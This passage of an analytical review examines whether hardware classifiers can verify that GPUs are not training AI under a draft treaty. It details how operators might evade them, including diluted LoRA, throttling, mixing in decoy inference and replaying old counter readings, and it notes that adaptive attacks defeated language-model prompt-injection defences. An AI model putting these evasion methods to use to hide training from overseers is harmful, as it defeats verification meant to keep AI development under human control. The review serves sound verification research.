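Unusually, Maia and colleagues also measured accuracy on unfamiliar hardware. They recorded six graphics cards and first trained the classifier on all of them, which gave accuracies from 88.6% to 96.5%. They then left the card being tested out of the training data. On one card, accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 93.9%, probably because the training data still included two very similar cards. On the oldest card, it fell from 96.5% to 61.3%.

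They also kept the operating system and other software unchanged, and warn that an update could change the signal. The MIT recordings came from one type of chip, and the Llama and Qwen recordings from a single GPU. A verifier would have to monitor several generations of chips, some of them newer than any in its recordings. It could collect new examples for each generation, but would need to label them correctly, perhaps using the temporary access to code that Scher and Thiergart suggest.

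#### Too little ordinary inference

Serving is far more varied than most of these datasets, so it's hard to predict from them how many false alarms a verifier would face. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) models the power draw of inference as shifts between prefill, decoding and idling, which depend on the traffic and on how the operator has set up the server. Patel and colleagues found that power also depends on the length of the prompts and the number of requests a server handles together. They tested single servers with a constant stream of requests, which is a reasonable way to find the highest power draw but doesn't reproduce the irregular demand of thousands of users.

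Sharing a chip makes recognition harder still. Maia and colleagues ran unrelated work on the same GPU as the network they were trying to identify. They had trained their classifier only on recordings without this extra work, and its accuracy fell below 50% once the extra work used roughly 45% to 50% of the GPU. An honest cloud provider might share chips between customers to save money.

Researchers normally count fine-tuning as training, so a classifier is scored as correct when it flags a fine-tuning job. But the draft treaty allows small training runs and some further training of existing models, so flagging a job within those limits is a false alarm. More accurate labels wouldn't solve this, because whether a job is allowed depends on its total computation and which model it changes, and a short recording doesn't show either.

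New kinds of permitted work will also keep appearing. Copos and Peisert's classifier could only choose among programs it had already seen, so it would have mislabeled any new program as one of those. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an open-set classifier, which can report that a job matches none of its known classes. The verifier must still decide what to do about unknown jobs. Investigating them all would burden operators who adopt new methods, and ignoring them would let a cheater avoid scrutiny by running jobs the classifier doesn't recognize.

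Part of the problem is a shortage of public data. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) notes that researchers lacked open recordings linking detailed changes in power use to the job and its settings. It provides labelled recordings of fine-tuning and inference, which should make it easier to test classifiers on work their developers didn't choose.

### Why more honest data wouldn't settle the matter

These flaws don't cast doubt on the basic finding. A meter on a rack, the sensors inside a chip and a cheap magnetic probe all picked up patterns that depend on the work being done. The studies came from different laboratories and used different hardware and methods, so leaked test data is unlikely to explain all of their results. Training and serving, as companies normally run them, also leave different traces. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that chip counters can reliably detect language model training, provided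 the operator is not adversarial.

Better tests of the same kind could not remove that condition. Suppose a classifier flagged all of 10,000 training samples that researchers had drawn independently and at random from honest training runs. If the classifier misses a share p of honest training, the probability of that result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The researchers could then be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 3 in 10,000 honest samples. But this estimate applies to the next sample only if that sample also comes at random from honest training. A cheater chooses the next sample, and can look for one of the rare cases that the classifier misses or train in a way that appears nowhere in the data because no honest operator would accept the delay it causes.

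Copos and Peisert recognised this limit and explicitly excluded deliberate evasion from their study. A classifier that learns only from honest work will rely on whatever separates the classes best, whether or not training physically requires it. In Tang and colleagues' data, the most useful features included the variance of the chip's utilisation and of its power draw. Such features, like the large swings in Patel and colleagues' training clusters, are excellent clues to how people train models today, but they depend on timing that an operator can change.

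## What happened when other detectors met adversaries who adapted

The closest precedent for classifying workloads against a cheater is software that Nvidia shipped in 2021. It had to recognise one kind of computation, cryptocurrency mining, on chips owned by the miners, who had a reason to evade it.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Cryptocurrency miners earn money roughly in proportion to their hash rate, the number of guesses their chips make per second at a mathematical puzzle. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying up Nvidia's gaming cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that Nvidia would respond by limiting mining on its next card, the RTX 3060. The card's driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, would detect features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%, according to the statement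 quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate*. Nvidia told reporters that the limit was "not just a driver thing", and Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* describes a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software.

The card went on sale on 25 February, and the limiter lasted 18 days. On 15 March, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported that Nvidia itself had released a test driver that restored full mining speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained that the company couldn't undo the mistake because the card accepted any driver with Nvidia's digital signature, and this driver was genuine, had no expiry date and was already in circulation. He estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at around $5 a day,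 enough to cover its $329 list price in a little over two months.

Nvidia introduced a second version in May 2021 and extended it to most cards of that generation. By August, the mining software company NiceHash had raised the hash rate to 70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Another program used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency. On 7 May 2022, NiceHash announced that it had removed the limit entirely, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported the next day.

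Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* checked the claim on one card, whose hash rate rose from 77 million per second to between 108 and 110 million. The starting rate was about 70% of the final rate, so it probably already included the partial workaround. A third version of the limiter, on two cards released in 2022, still worked in that test. On 19 May, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash had recovered 90% of the normal rate on those cards too.

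The second version cut Ethereum miners' output by half at first, by 30% after about three months, and not at all after a year. Nvidia may still have benefited from the delay, because by May 2022 card prices were falling and Ethereum was preparing to stop using mining.

The episode is weaker evidence about classifiers than about whole monitoring systems. The first version failed because Nvidia released the wrong driver, not because anyone disguised mining as something else. Tom's Hardware measured how much speed NiceHash recovered but didn't explain how, so NiceHash may have either fooled the detection or disabled the slowdown.

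### Covert mining and the miner's profit

Cryptojackers are criminals who secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) used hardware performance counters to detect this mining. These counters record events inside a processor, such as failed look-ups in its fast memory. The recordings covered mining of 11 cryptocurrencies and 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls and a game. A random forest distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on another.

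The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 99.7% or higher on Bitcoin mining programs that it hadn't learned from. But Bitcoin was only one of the 22 tasks, so the classifier could still have missed the unfamiliar program around 7% of the time. The result makes sense, because every program that mines a given currency has to run the same algorithm. However, the programs were only unfamiliar to the classifier, and nobody had disguised them.

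Gangwal and colleagues argue, without testing it, that disguise would reduce a cryptojacker's profit. The cryptojacker could mine less, or run extra computations to obscure the pattern in the counters, but both would lower the hash rate. The researchers assume that the attacker wants as much profit as possible. Rahman and Tajdari compare this loss of profit with the throughput that a developer gives up to disguise training.

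The assumption is too strong even for miners. A cryptojacker who gets caught earns nothing from that machine, so he should prefer half the output to none. Slow mining can still be worthwhile because the victim pays for the electricity. Gangwal and colleagues themselves note that some cryptojackers stop mining while the victim is using the computer.

In *MagTracer*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor against a computer's case and looked for a regular pulse that mining produces as the chip hands out batches of work. Across 14 GPU models, they detected more than 98% of mining on average, with false alarms below 0.7%. They then tested whether several disguises could evade detection on one GPU model.

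Scrambling the mining program's file, a common way to evade antivirus software, did not hide the physical activity, and detection stayed above 98%. Pauses worked better, but the detector still caught at least 81% of mining when the program was idle for up to 77% of the time. Detection fell beyond that point, which Xiao and colleagues consider acceptable because such slow mining is unprofitable. Training that ran only 23% of the time would need about 4.3 times as long or 4.3 times as many chips, but a state that wanted the model badly enough might accept that.

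They also tried three disguises aimed at the magnetic signal itself. Random delays left detection at 99.4%, and splitting the work into parallel streams left it at 100%. Running two mining algorithms at once reduced it to 70.6%. Each algorithm ran at half speed, so the miner lost little overall if both currencies paid about equally well. The most effective of the three disguises therefore cost the miner little, which is not what one would expect from the argument about profit.

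### Published defences under re-test

Machine learning has a longer record of such contests. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers proposed many defences, which others then tried to break. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts two early attempts, in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they examined, and Athalye and colleagues later circumvented seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference.

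Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr's team attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. The defences' designers all acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one group that didn't reply.

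Tramèr and colleagues found that the original tests had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Their own attacks were simpler, but no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences. They conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, which is a problem for a verifier who wants a standard test for classifiers.

Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 of them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another re-test in which all eight defences failed.

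These counts probably overstate how often defences fail, because researchers who fail to break a defence are less likely to write a paper about it. One method that has held up fairly well is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked examples. *Laundering AI Authority* notes that it scales poorly to large models and gives little protection against other kinds of attack. Adding disguised training runs to a workload classifier's data applies the same idea. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model trained only on weak attacks will not resist stronger ones.

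Evaders don't always win, though. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests ways to hide whether particular data went into training. One of them reduced a detector's score to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adapting the detector raised its score to as much as 0.694. Here the detection side had the advantage of moving last. A verifier who kept old recordings could gain the same advantage by running an improved classifier on readings the operator can no longer change.

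### What each level of test supports

Gangwal and colleagues' 100% and Xiao and colleagues' 98% both come from tests on honest data, so they support claims only about honest operators.

Researchers can also disguise training runs themselves, train the classifier on some of them and test it on others. A good score means the classifier will probably catch an operator who copies a disguise from the researchers' list. Many of the near-zero attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned came from tests against similar fixed lists.

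A held-out strategy test leaves one kind of disguise out of the classifier's training data and then tests on it. Success shows that the classifier can catch some disguises it wasn't trained on. But the same researchers usually invent all of the disguises, so an outsider's disguise may differ more from theirs than theirs do from one another. The lowest result also matters more than the average. A classifier that catches every sample from 19 kinds of disguise and none from the twentieth averages 95%, but it never catches a cheater who finds the twentieth.

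Papers differ on how much the adversary in a white-box test knows. Tramèr and colleagues' adversary knew everything about the model, including its internal weights. The adaptive adversary in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* knew the decision rules but not the weights, and had up to ten rounds of attempts. A detection rate from such a test therefore means little unless the researchers report what the adversary knew and how hard it tried. (Whether a verifier should expect real operators to have this knowledge is a separate question, which depends partly on secrecy.)

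One successful attack proves that a classifier can fail, but when an attack doesn't work, we learn only that the people who tried it didn't find a way. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences, which is a good reason to give less weight to a designer's failed attack on his own classifier.

An open challenge invites outsiders to try to evade detection. If many capable people have access, time and a reward and still fail, a verifier can claim that evasion is hard for people with those resources. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. Nvidia in effect held an open challenge too, because miners could profit from evasion. If the challenge had ended in August 2021, Nvidia could have reported that evasion still reduced output by 30%. Nine months later, miners could evade with no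 loss of output. Rahman and Tajdari, who also tested their classifier at the lower levels, have invited others to attack it, but the invitation provides evidence only if people accept it.

### The price of a disguise

A detection rate on its own leaves out how much the cheater had to give up. One way to include this is to define

D(c) = the lowest detection rate among all disguises that cost no more than c,

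where c might be the extra computation needed to train the same model. D(c) can only stay level or fall as c grows, because a richer cheater can still use every cheap disguise. Researchers can test only some of the possible disguises, so the lowest rate they measure at a given cost is an upper limit on D(c). The true value may be lower.

In Xiao and colleagues' results, a miner who pauses 77% of the time has a detection rate of about 81%. A miner who runs two algorithms at once gives up far less and has a detection rate of 70.6%, so no sensible miner would choose to pause. For a miner who gives up little, D(c) is therefore at most about 71%, compared with 98% in the tests where miners did not try to evade detection.

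When researchers claim that an image classifier is robust to adversarial examples, they similarly specify how far the attacker may alter the image, because anyone could fool the classifier by replacing the image altogether. The corresponding limit for disguising training is the operator's budget.

The same slowdown can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how many chips the cheater has. Suppose a disguise doubles the computation needed to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. With 16 H100s, the run would take about four years instead of two, and the chips might be obsolete before it finished. With 1,000 H100s, it would take less than four weeks instead of less than two. Researchers should also check the quality of the finished model, because a disguise that keeps the chips busy but makes the model learn badly hinders the cheater more than its throughput suggests.

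### Where the analogy fails

Miners could experiment freely because they saw their hash rate within moments of trying something and lost only time if it failed. Suppose each new disguise has a one in five chance of working, independently of the others. A miner who tries 20 has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.8²⁰). A state that gets only one attempt has a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of being caught, which could bring sanctions or end the agreement.

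But this difference disappears if the state can test its disguises in private. With a copy of the classifier and a few unmonitored chips, it could discard the disguises that failed, as the miners did, and use only one that worked.

The state must also stay hidden for much longer. Nvidia's limiter slowed a card only while it was detecting mining, with no penalty for earlier mining, whereas a verifier can add up evidence over a whole training run. With one sample every five minutes, a two-week run produces 4,032 samples. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest facility would set off about 40 alarms. A disguise that cut the detection rate to 10% would still set off about 400. This comparison works only if the verifier has a reliable estimate of that facility's false-alarm rate under honest use.

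Another reason the record on adversarial examples may overstate the threat to workload classifiers is that someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel directly. An operator who doesn't tamper with the instruments can change the readings only by changing the computation, which must still train a model. This rules out many patterns that might otherwise fool the classifier, but nobody can infer from the image results how many remain.

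In other respects the state is better placed than a miner. It doesn't need to make a profit, so it can accept costs that would put a miner out of business. If it hides one training run, it also keeps the model even if the verifier later learns to recognise the disguise, whereas a miner has to keep getting around the limiter to earn anything more.

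## Adversarial tests of classifiers that read chip counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier that reads chip counters can detect training deliberately disguised as inference. They built a classifier, wrote disguised training jobs to fool it, retrained it on those jobs and then looked for new disguises. They completed five such rounds and published the results in June 2026. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would need a classifier of this kind, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia.

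### The recordings and the classifier

The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, ranging from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 446 undisguised and 421 disguised. The other 537 were undisguised runs of permitted work. They included 352 inference runs, mostly with language models, and 185 other jobs such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

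The nine counters cover power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds, how busy the chip's processor and memory are, and the data passing in each direction between the chip and its host computer. One reading a second is too slow to trace the phases of a training step, so the classifier has to rely on slower changes and on how widely the readings scatter.

The runs took about 65 hours in total, or less than three minutes each on average, so the recordings contain a lot of startup. A large training run lasts for weeks, and a verifier would mostly see the middle of it. This difference could make classification look either harder or easier than it would be in practice. The classifier for the MIT recordings did worse on the first minute of a job than on the middle, but one of the improvements that Rahman and Tajdari made later relies on how memory fills up at the start.

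The classifier cuts each recording into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long in the main test, and computes 166 features for each window. Most are simple statistics about one counter, such as its average or spread. Others compare activity, power or memory use with its value a few seconds earlier to detect repetition. Both stages of the classifier are random forests of 400 trees. In the main test, a random forest was right 98.2% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, was right 89.8% of the time, so much of the evidence lies in combinations of features.

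The classifier was also accurate on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari left each of nine GPU models out of the training data in turn, accuracy on the omitted model was above 99% for the B200 and 100% for the other eight. The magnetic sensor was much less accurate on the oldest graphics card in its test. The classifier's accuracy depended on training with recordings from a range of chips, though, because a classifier trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari don't report a test that combined an unfamiliar chip with an unfamiliar disguise.

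### Results by class of disguise

The first classifier was trained only on undisguised workloads. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one workload at a time, it classified the missing workload with an average accuracy of 97.6%. They then tested it on 18 families of disguise. It detected at least 90% of the disguised training in six families but no more than 36% in seven others, and it missed one disguise every time.

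After each round, the researchers added the new disguised runs to the training data. The retrained classifier detected 100% of the runs from every family in its training data. The researchers also ran a held-out strategy test for each family. The first row of the table gives accuracy, and the other rows give detection rates.

| Workload | Families | Trained on honest work only | Trained on this disguise too | Trained on other disguises, this one held out |
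|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest workloads, one held out at a time | – | 97.6% | – | – |
| Changing how hard or how steadily the chip works | 6 | 0–96% | 100% | 59.1–100% |
| Reducing memory use | 1 | 18% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Imitating other kinds of work | 2 | 18–36% | 100% | 99.1–100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 3 | 52–100% | 100% | 87.3–100% |
| Combining several disguises | 2 | 19–100% | 100% | 97.6–100% |
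| Disguising training on several chips | 4 | 72–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| White-box, full fine-tuning | 1 | not tested | 100% | 87.4% |
| White-box, diluted LoRA | 1 | not tested | 100% | 42.6% |
| Mean without the white-box families | 18 | – | 100% | 95.2% |
| Mean of all families | 20 | – | 100% | 92.2% |

Training the classifier on some disguises helped it detect others. Detection of the memory-reducing family rose from 18% to 98.2%, although the classifier had not been trained on any examples of that family. Detection of the least detectable family in the first group rose less, from 11% to 59.1%.

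The means weight every family equally, so the four multi-chip families, all close to 100%, raise them. The mean over the other 16 families is 90.2%. The lowest figure, 42.6% for diluted LoRA, is itself a mean over three variants, so at least one variant scored 42.6% or lower, possibly much lower.

### What the 98.2% figure measures

The result people usually cite from Rahman and Tajdari, an accuracy of 98.2%, covers disguised runs as well as honest ones. The abstract correctly describes it as accuracy "across the whole corpus". Readers often take it for the result on honest workloads, because the section that reports it introduces it as a baseline without adversaries. According to a footnote in that section, the test used 1,396 runs. Only 983 runs in the corpus are undisguised, so at least 413 of the runs tested must have been disguised.

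The 98.2% also largely reflects performance on disguises that the classifier was trained on, rather than new ones. It comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the runs into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth and rotated. They sensibly kept all the windows from a run in the same group to avoid testing on near-copies, but other runs with the same disguise could still be in the training data. The test on honest work left whole workloads out of training, which explains how its score, 97.6%, can be lower.

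Several later papers quote the number wrongly or without this context:

- Gargiulo and Kulp give 98.2% as the mean over all 20 families when each was held out, white-box attacks included. The correct figure for that test is 92.2%.
- Kimpson and colleagues write that accuracy falls from 98.2% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, which makes 98.2% look like the figure for undisguised work.
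- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, contrasts 98% with the fall to 43% and doesn't mention that the higher figure already includes disguised runs.

The classifier is 97.6% accurate on honest work, but its detection rates on disguised work range from 0% to 100%. A classifier trained on some disguises and tested on another scores 92.2% on average and 42.6% at worst.

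The pooled test also produced the 3.06% false-alarm rate. Every disguised run was training, so all of these false alarms came from honest work. This rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a classifier with data from all nine GPU models is 100% accurate on new, undisguised workloads. Perhaps one figure counts whole runs and the other counts windows, but Rahman and Tajdari don't explain the difference. The 3.06% figure is safer for a verifier to plan with.

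### Which features helped

After the third round, in which the evader passed training off as inference, Rahman and Tajdari gave the classifier features for how closely power draw and memory use move together and for cumulative energy, which a busy server can match. After the fifth round, they added features for how quickly memory fills and levels off. They credit these additions with catching the hardest disguises on single chips.

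It is hard to tell how much the features helped, because each time the researchers also retrained the classifier on new disguised runs. After the fifth round, they also collected more recordings of honest language-model inference. They don't report the effect of each change separately.

The held-out rates are probably too high for the disguise families that prompted a new feature. Rahman and Tajdari designed these features after seeing the disguises that had fooled the classifier. When they later held out one of those disguises, they removed its recordings from the training data but presumably kept the features they had designed in response to it. A verifier who met a truly new disguise would have neither the recordings nor the features. The features for memory growth may also be less useful outside the laboratory, because that growth happens mainly at the start of a run, and a run can last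 for weeks.

Rahman and Tajdari also used a cheap smart plug to measure power at the wall socket for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. On honest AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the GPU reported for itself. Four of the disguises increased this gap to between 180 and 230 watts because they made the host computer's own processor work hard. The extra power is a useful clue that the GPU's counters can't register, but it would be harder to notice in a data centre, since one meter might cover many chips and their hosts, and an honest job can also keep a host processor busy.

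### Why training on several chips was harder to disguise

Rahman and Tajdari ran two of the disguises on both one chip and several, which allows a direct comparison. In the first, a model keeps learning while it appears to be serving requests. The classifier trained only on honest work caught 57% of this on one chip and 100% on several. The second disguise mixes inference into training, and detection rose from 52–60% on one chip to 87–94% on several. A version of this disguise that staggered the chips' activity lowered detection to 72%.

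Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients as well as compute them, so an evader has more to hide. Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier learned to recognise this exchange in traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips in the same machine. But none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, and the paper elsewhere lists it among the extra signals a fuller monitor could use. The classifier could only have detected the exchange's effects on other readings, such as a dip in power while chips wait for data. These effects would still be a real signal, though less direct than the paper suggests.

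The detection rates of 99.6% or more also depended on training on close relatives of the disguise being tested. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one multi-chip family, they left the other three in the training data, along with many honest multi-chip runs. The classifier from the third round had trained only on single-chip disguises, and its detection rate was as low as 71% when first tested on multi-chip ones. The rate was 72% for the classifier with no adversarial training, so three rounds of it had made no difference to the worst multi-chip case.

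Even so, this is the most encouraging result in the paper for a verifier, because nobody can train a large model on one chip in a reasonable time. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in a single machine, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to larger runs. In all four multi-chip disguises, each chip held a complete copy of the model, which is impossible for the largest models. A run on 1,000 chips would have to divide the model among them and send data between machines over a network, and the operator would have far more choice about when and how the chips communicate. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive for the same reason as small ones, but they list this as a question for future experiments.

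### Whether defenders have the advantage

The paper concludes that "defenders are structurally favored". Its best evidence, apart from the multi-chip results, is that the classifier got better at detecting disguises it hadn't seen. The lowest held-out detection rate was 59% for the families from the first round, 80% for the second, 87% for the third and 98% for the fourth. Part of this improvement may come from having more training data. According to the appendix, the classifier in each held-out test was trained only on disguises from the same and earlier rounds, so it had more examples to learn from in later rounds. (The main text says it was trained on all the other families.) But if a verifier can keep collecting examples and detection keeps improving, the verifier still has an advantage.

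The researchers first tested each new set of disguises against the classifier from the previous round, which is the closest the experiment comes to a cheater trying something new on a deployed system. Detection of the least visible disguise was 20% in the second round, 48% in the third and 71% in the fourth. In the fifth round, white-box evaders escaped detection up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained the classifier.

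Retraining then brought detection of every family to 100%, but only because the people who wrote the disguises supplied labelled recordings of them. The experiment also always let the defender respond last. A real cheater would not supply recordings and would often have the last move. A verifier who suspected a new method would have to reproduce it, or catch someone using it, before retraining the classifier on it, and by then the hidden run might be over.

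The results also depend on who wrote the disguises. Rahman and Tajdari know their own classifier and had good reason to look for its weaknesses, but they are two people with a limited computing budget. They wrote all the disguises in PyTorch, a standard software framework for AI, and acknowledge that none used custom low-level code, which would give an evader finer control over what the chip does from moment to moment. Leading AI developers routinely write such code to make their models faster, so the most capable potential cheaters already have the necessary staff.

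#### Ordinary serving and false alarms

The data on permitted workloads also has a gap. The inference runs included models with up to 671 billion parameters, but Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't reproduce a server answering many users at once. Serving many users is the main activity the draft treaty would permit, and the most natural one for a cheater to imitate. Its irregular load might sometimes resemble a disguised training run. If it does, the verifier will have to accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and catch less training. The recordings can't show how large this effect would be.

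A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, an honest operator's chip would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and 1,000 such chips would set off about 88,000. An inspectorate could not follow up each one, so it would have to look for chips that the classifier flags unusually often.

This could work very well if the errors are spread evenly across workloads. Even at a detection rate of 42.6%, a chip running diluted LoRA would set off about 1,227 alarms a day, against 88 on an honest chip. But the 3.06% false alarm rate could also come almost entirely from a few honest workloads that the classifier gets wrong nearly every time. Chips running those workloads would look like they were training all day, and averaging would not clear them. The paper doesn't break its false alarms down by workload, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

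The second case does occur with a similar classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp published a random forest for their current probe that was trained on disguised as well as honest training runs. Kimpson applied it to new recordings from another experiment, where it flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training. A version trained only on honest work flagged 2.4% of the same windows. Teaching a classifier to catch disguises can therefore raise its false-alarm rate on permitted work that wasn't in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate for the pooled test but none for the classifier before hardening, so it's unclear whether their rounds of retraining had the same side effect.

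The paper also argues, in the defender's favor, that dilution and idle time would make a frontier training run too expensive. This may well be right, but the paper doesn't report how fast its disguised runs trained, so we can't yet tell how much it would cost an operator to reach a given detection rate. For example, the classifier catches one family of disguised runs 59% of the time, but that disguise could add a little to the operator's costs or more than the operator could afford.

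The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. On a machine with up to eight chips, and with counters that nobody can falsify, a classifier reliably catches known disguises and usually catches new ones that resemble them. A new disguise unlike the known ones has a good chance of working the first time, at least on a single chip.

### Outside tests since June 2026

Anyone who takes up the invitation to attack the classifier can use Rahman and Tajdari's published source code for every workload, including the disguised ones. As of late November 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication or an attack. The papers that cite the work mostly concern other sensors. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, the closest parallel, appeared at the same machine-learning conference, but its abstract mentions no attempts at evasion.

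WorkloadTruth, a software tool that cites the paper as prior research, doesn't fill the gap either. It applies fixed thresholds to four features and is meant to help companies find jobs billed under the wrong category or servers that have started training without approval. According to its documentation, it isn't a tool for regulatory audits.

Rahman is planning a second study to address forged counter readings. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes the plan on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects. The budget covers six graphics cards, a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a current probe. He intends to use this equipment to repeat his existing experiments and run new ones.

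## Adversarial tests with a sensor the verifier owns

An operator can fool a classifier that reads chip counters by replaying old readings from serving while the chip trains. The classifier will label the work as inference because the readings did come from inference. In his funding proposal on Manifund, Rahman traces this weakness to flaws in Nvidia's software libraries and to the operating system that runs alongside the job. Nvidia could fix its libraries, but an operator who owns the machine would still control the operating system.

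### Protecting the counters

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a monitoring system would need in addition to a classifier. First, the monitoring program must read the counters from a source the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). Second, the chip must sign the readings with a cryptographic key held in its hardware, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. Each signature must also cover a fresh random number, or the operator could resend old signed readings. Third, the machine must check the monitoring software at startup, or the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

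*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing could work. The chip creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and shares the other before any measurements begin. Anyone with the shared key can check that a reading came from that chip. Ideally, the chip would take its measurements inside a secure enclave, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine can't inspect or change. But a signature can't show that the operator has reported every chip, so the verifier also needs evidence of which chips are connected to each other.

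O'Gara and colleagues think that software updates alone could provide some of these mechanisms by using security features that chips already have. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* lists several successful attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves. It also notes that Nvidia doesn't claim the H100's protected mode can withstand advanced physical attacks, which an operator with the chip in its own building is well placed to attempt. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, as of November 2026, neither tamper-resistant reading of the counters nor verified monitoring firmware exists. They think a verifier could add external sensors, secured against tampering, to existing data centres.

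### Recording the current of one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a verifier-owned sensor in September 2026. They ran 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on one H200 GPU. For each model, they recorded inference and three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient accumulation. They made ten five-second recordings of each workload, reloading the model before each one, for a total of 680. Another 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting, copying memory and sitting idle.

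Their classifier is a two-stage random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's. Most of its 30 features describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and none depends on the signal's overall strength. On language models absent from its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "training".

The inference recordings contain only prefill, with the same batch size and text length as the training runs. This makes the test harder in one respect, because prefill resembles training more closely than decoding does. But chatbots also spend much of their time decoding, which the data don't include, so a verifier can't infer from the 97% how often the classifier would raise false alarms on an ordinary server.

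The probe's very high sampling rate mattered little for accuracy, which fell only to 94.6% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept one sample in 256, or about 38,000 a second. The lower rate would make continuous recording much easier. At two bytes per sample, it produces less than 7 gigabytes per chip per day, compared with about 1.7 terabytes at the full rate.

### Four disguises

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 170 recordings of each disguise, again using all 17 models. One disguise splits the optimizer update into pieces and runs inference between them. Throttling limits how hard the chip works. Dilution adds decoy inference between full training steps, and diluted LoRA does the same with LoRA's much smaller updates. The table shows detection rates for three versions of the classifier and how much each disguise reduced training throughput.

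| Disguise | Trained on honest work only | Trained on other disguises, this one held out | Trained on every disguise, this model held out | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Split optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% | 34–69% |
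| Diluted LoRA, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals for the average across models, not the lowest and highest results, so detection of diluted LoRA could have been below 48% on some models.

In the held-out strategy tests, the classifier detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, but it had been trained on other recordings of the same 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp tested new disguises and new models separately, whereas a cheater would probably use both at once. They also tested each disguise on its own, so the effect of combining disguises is unknown.

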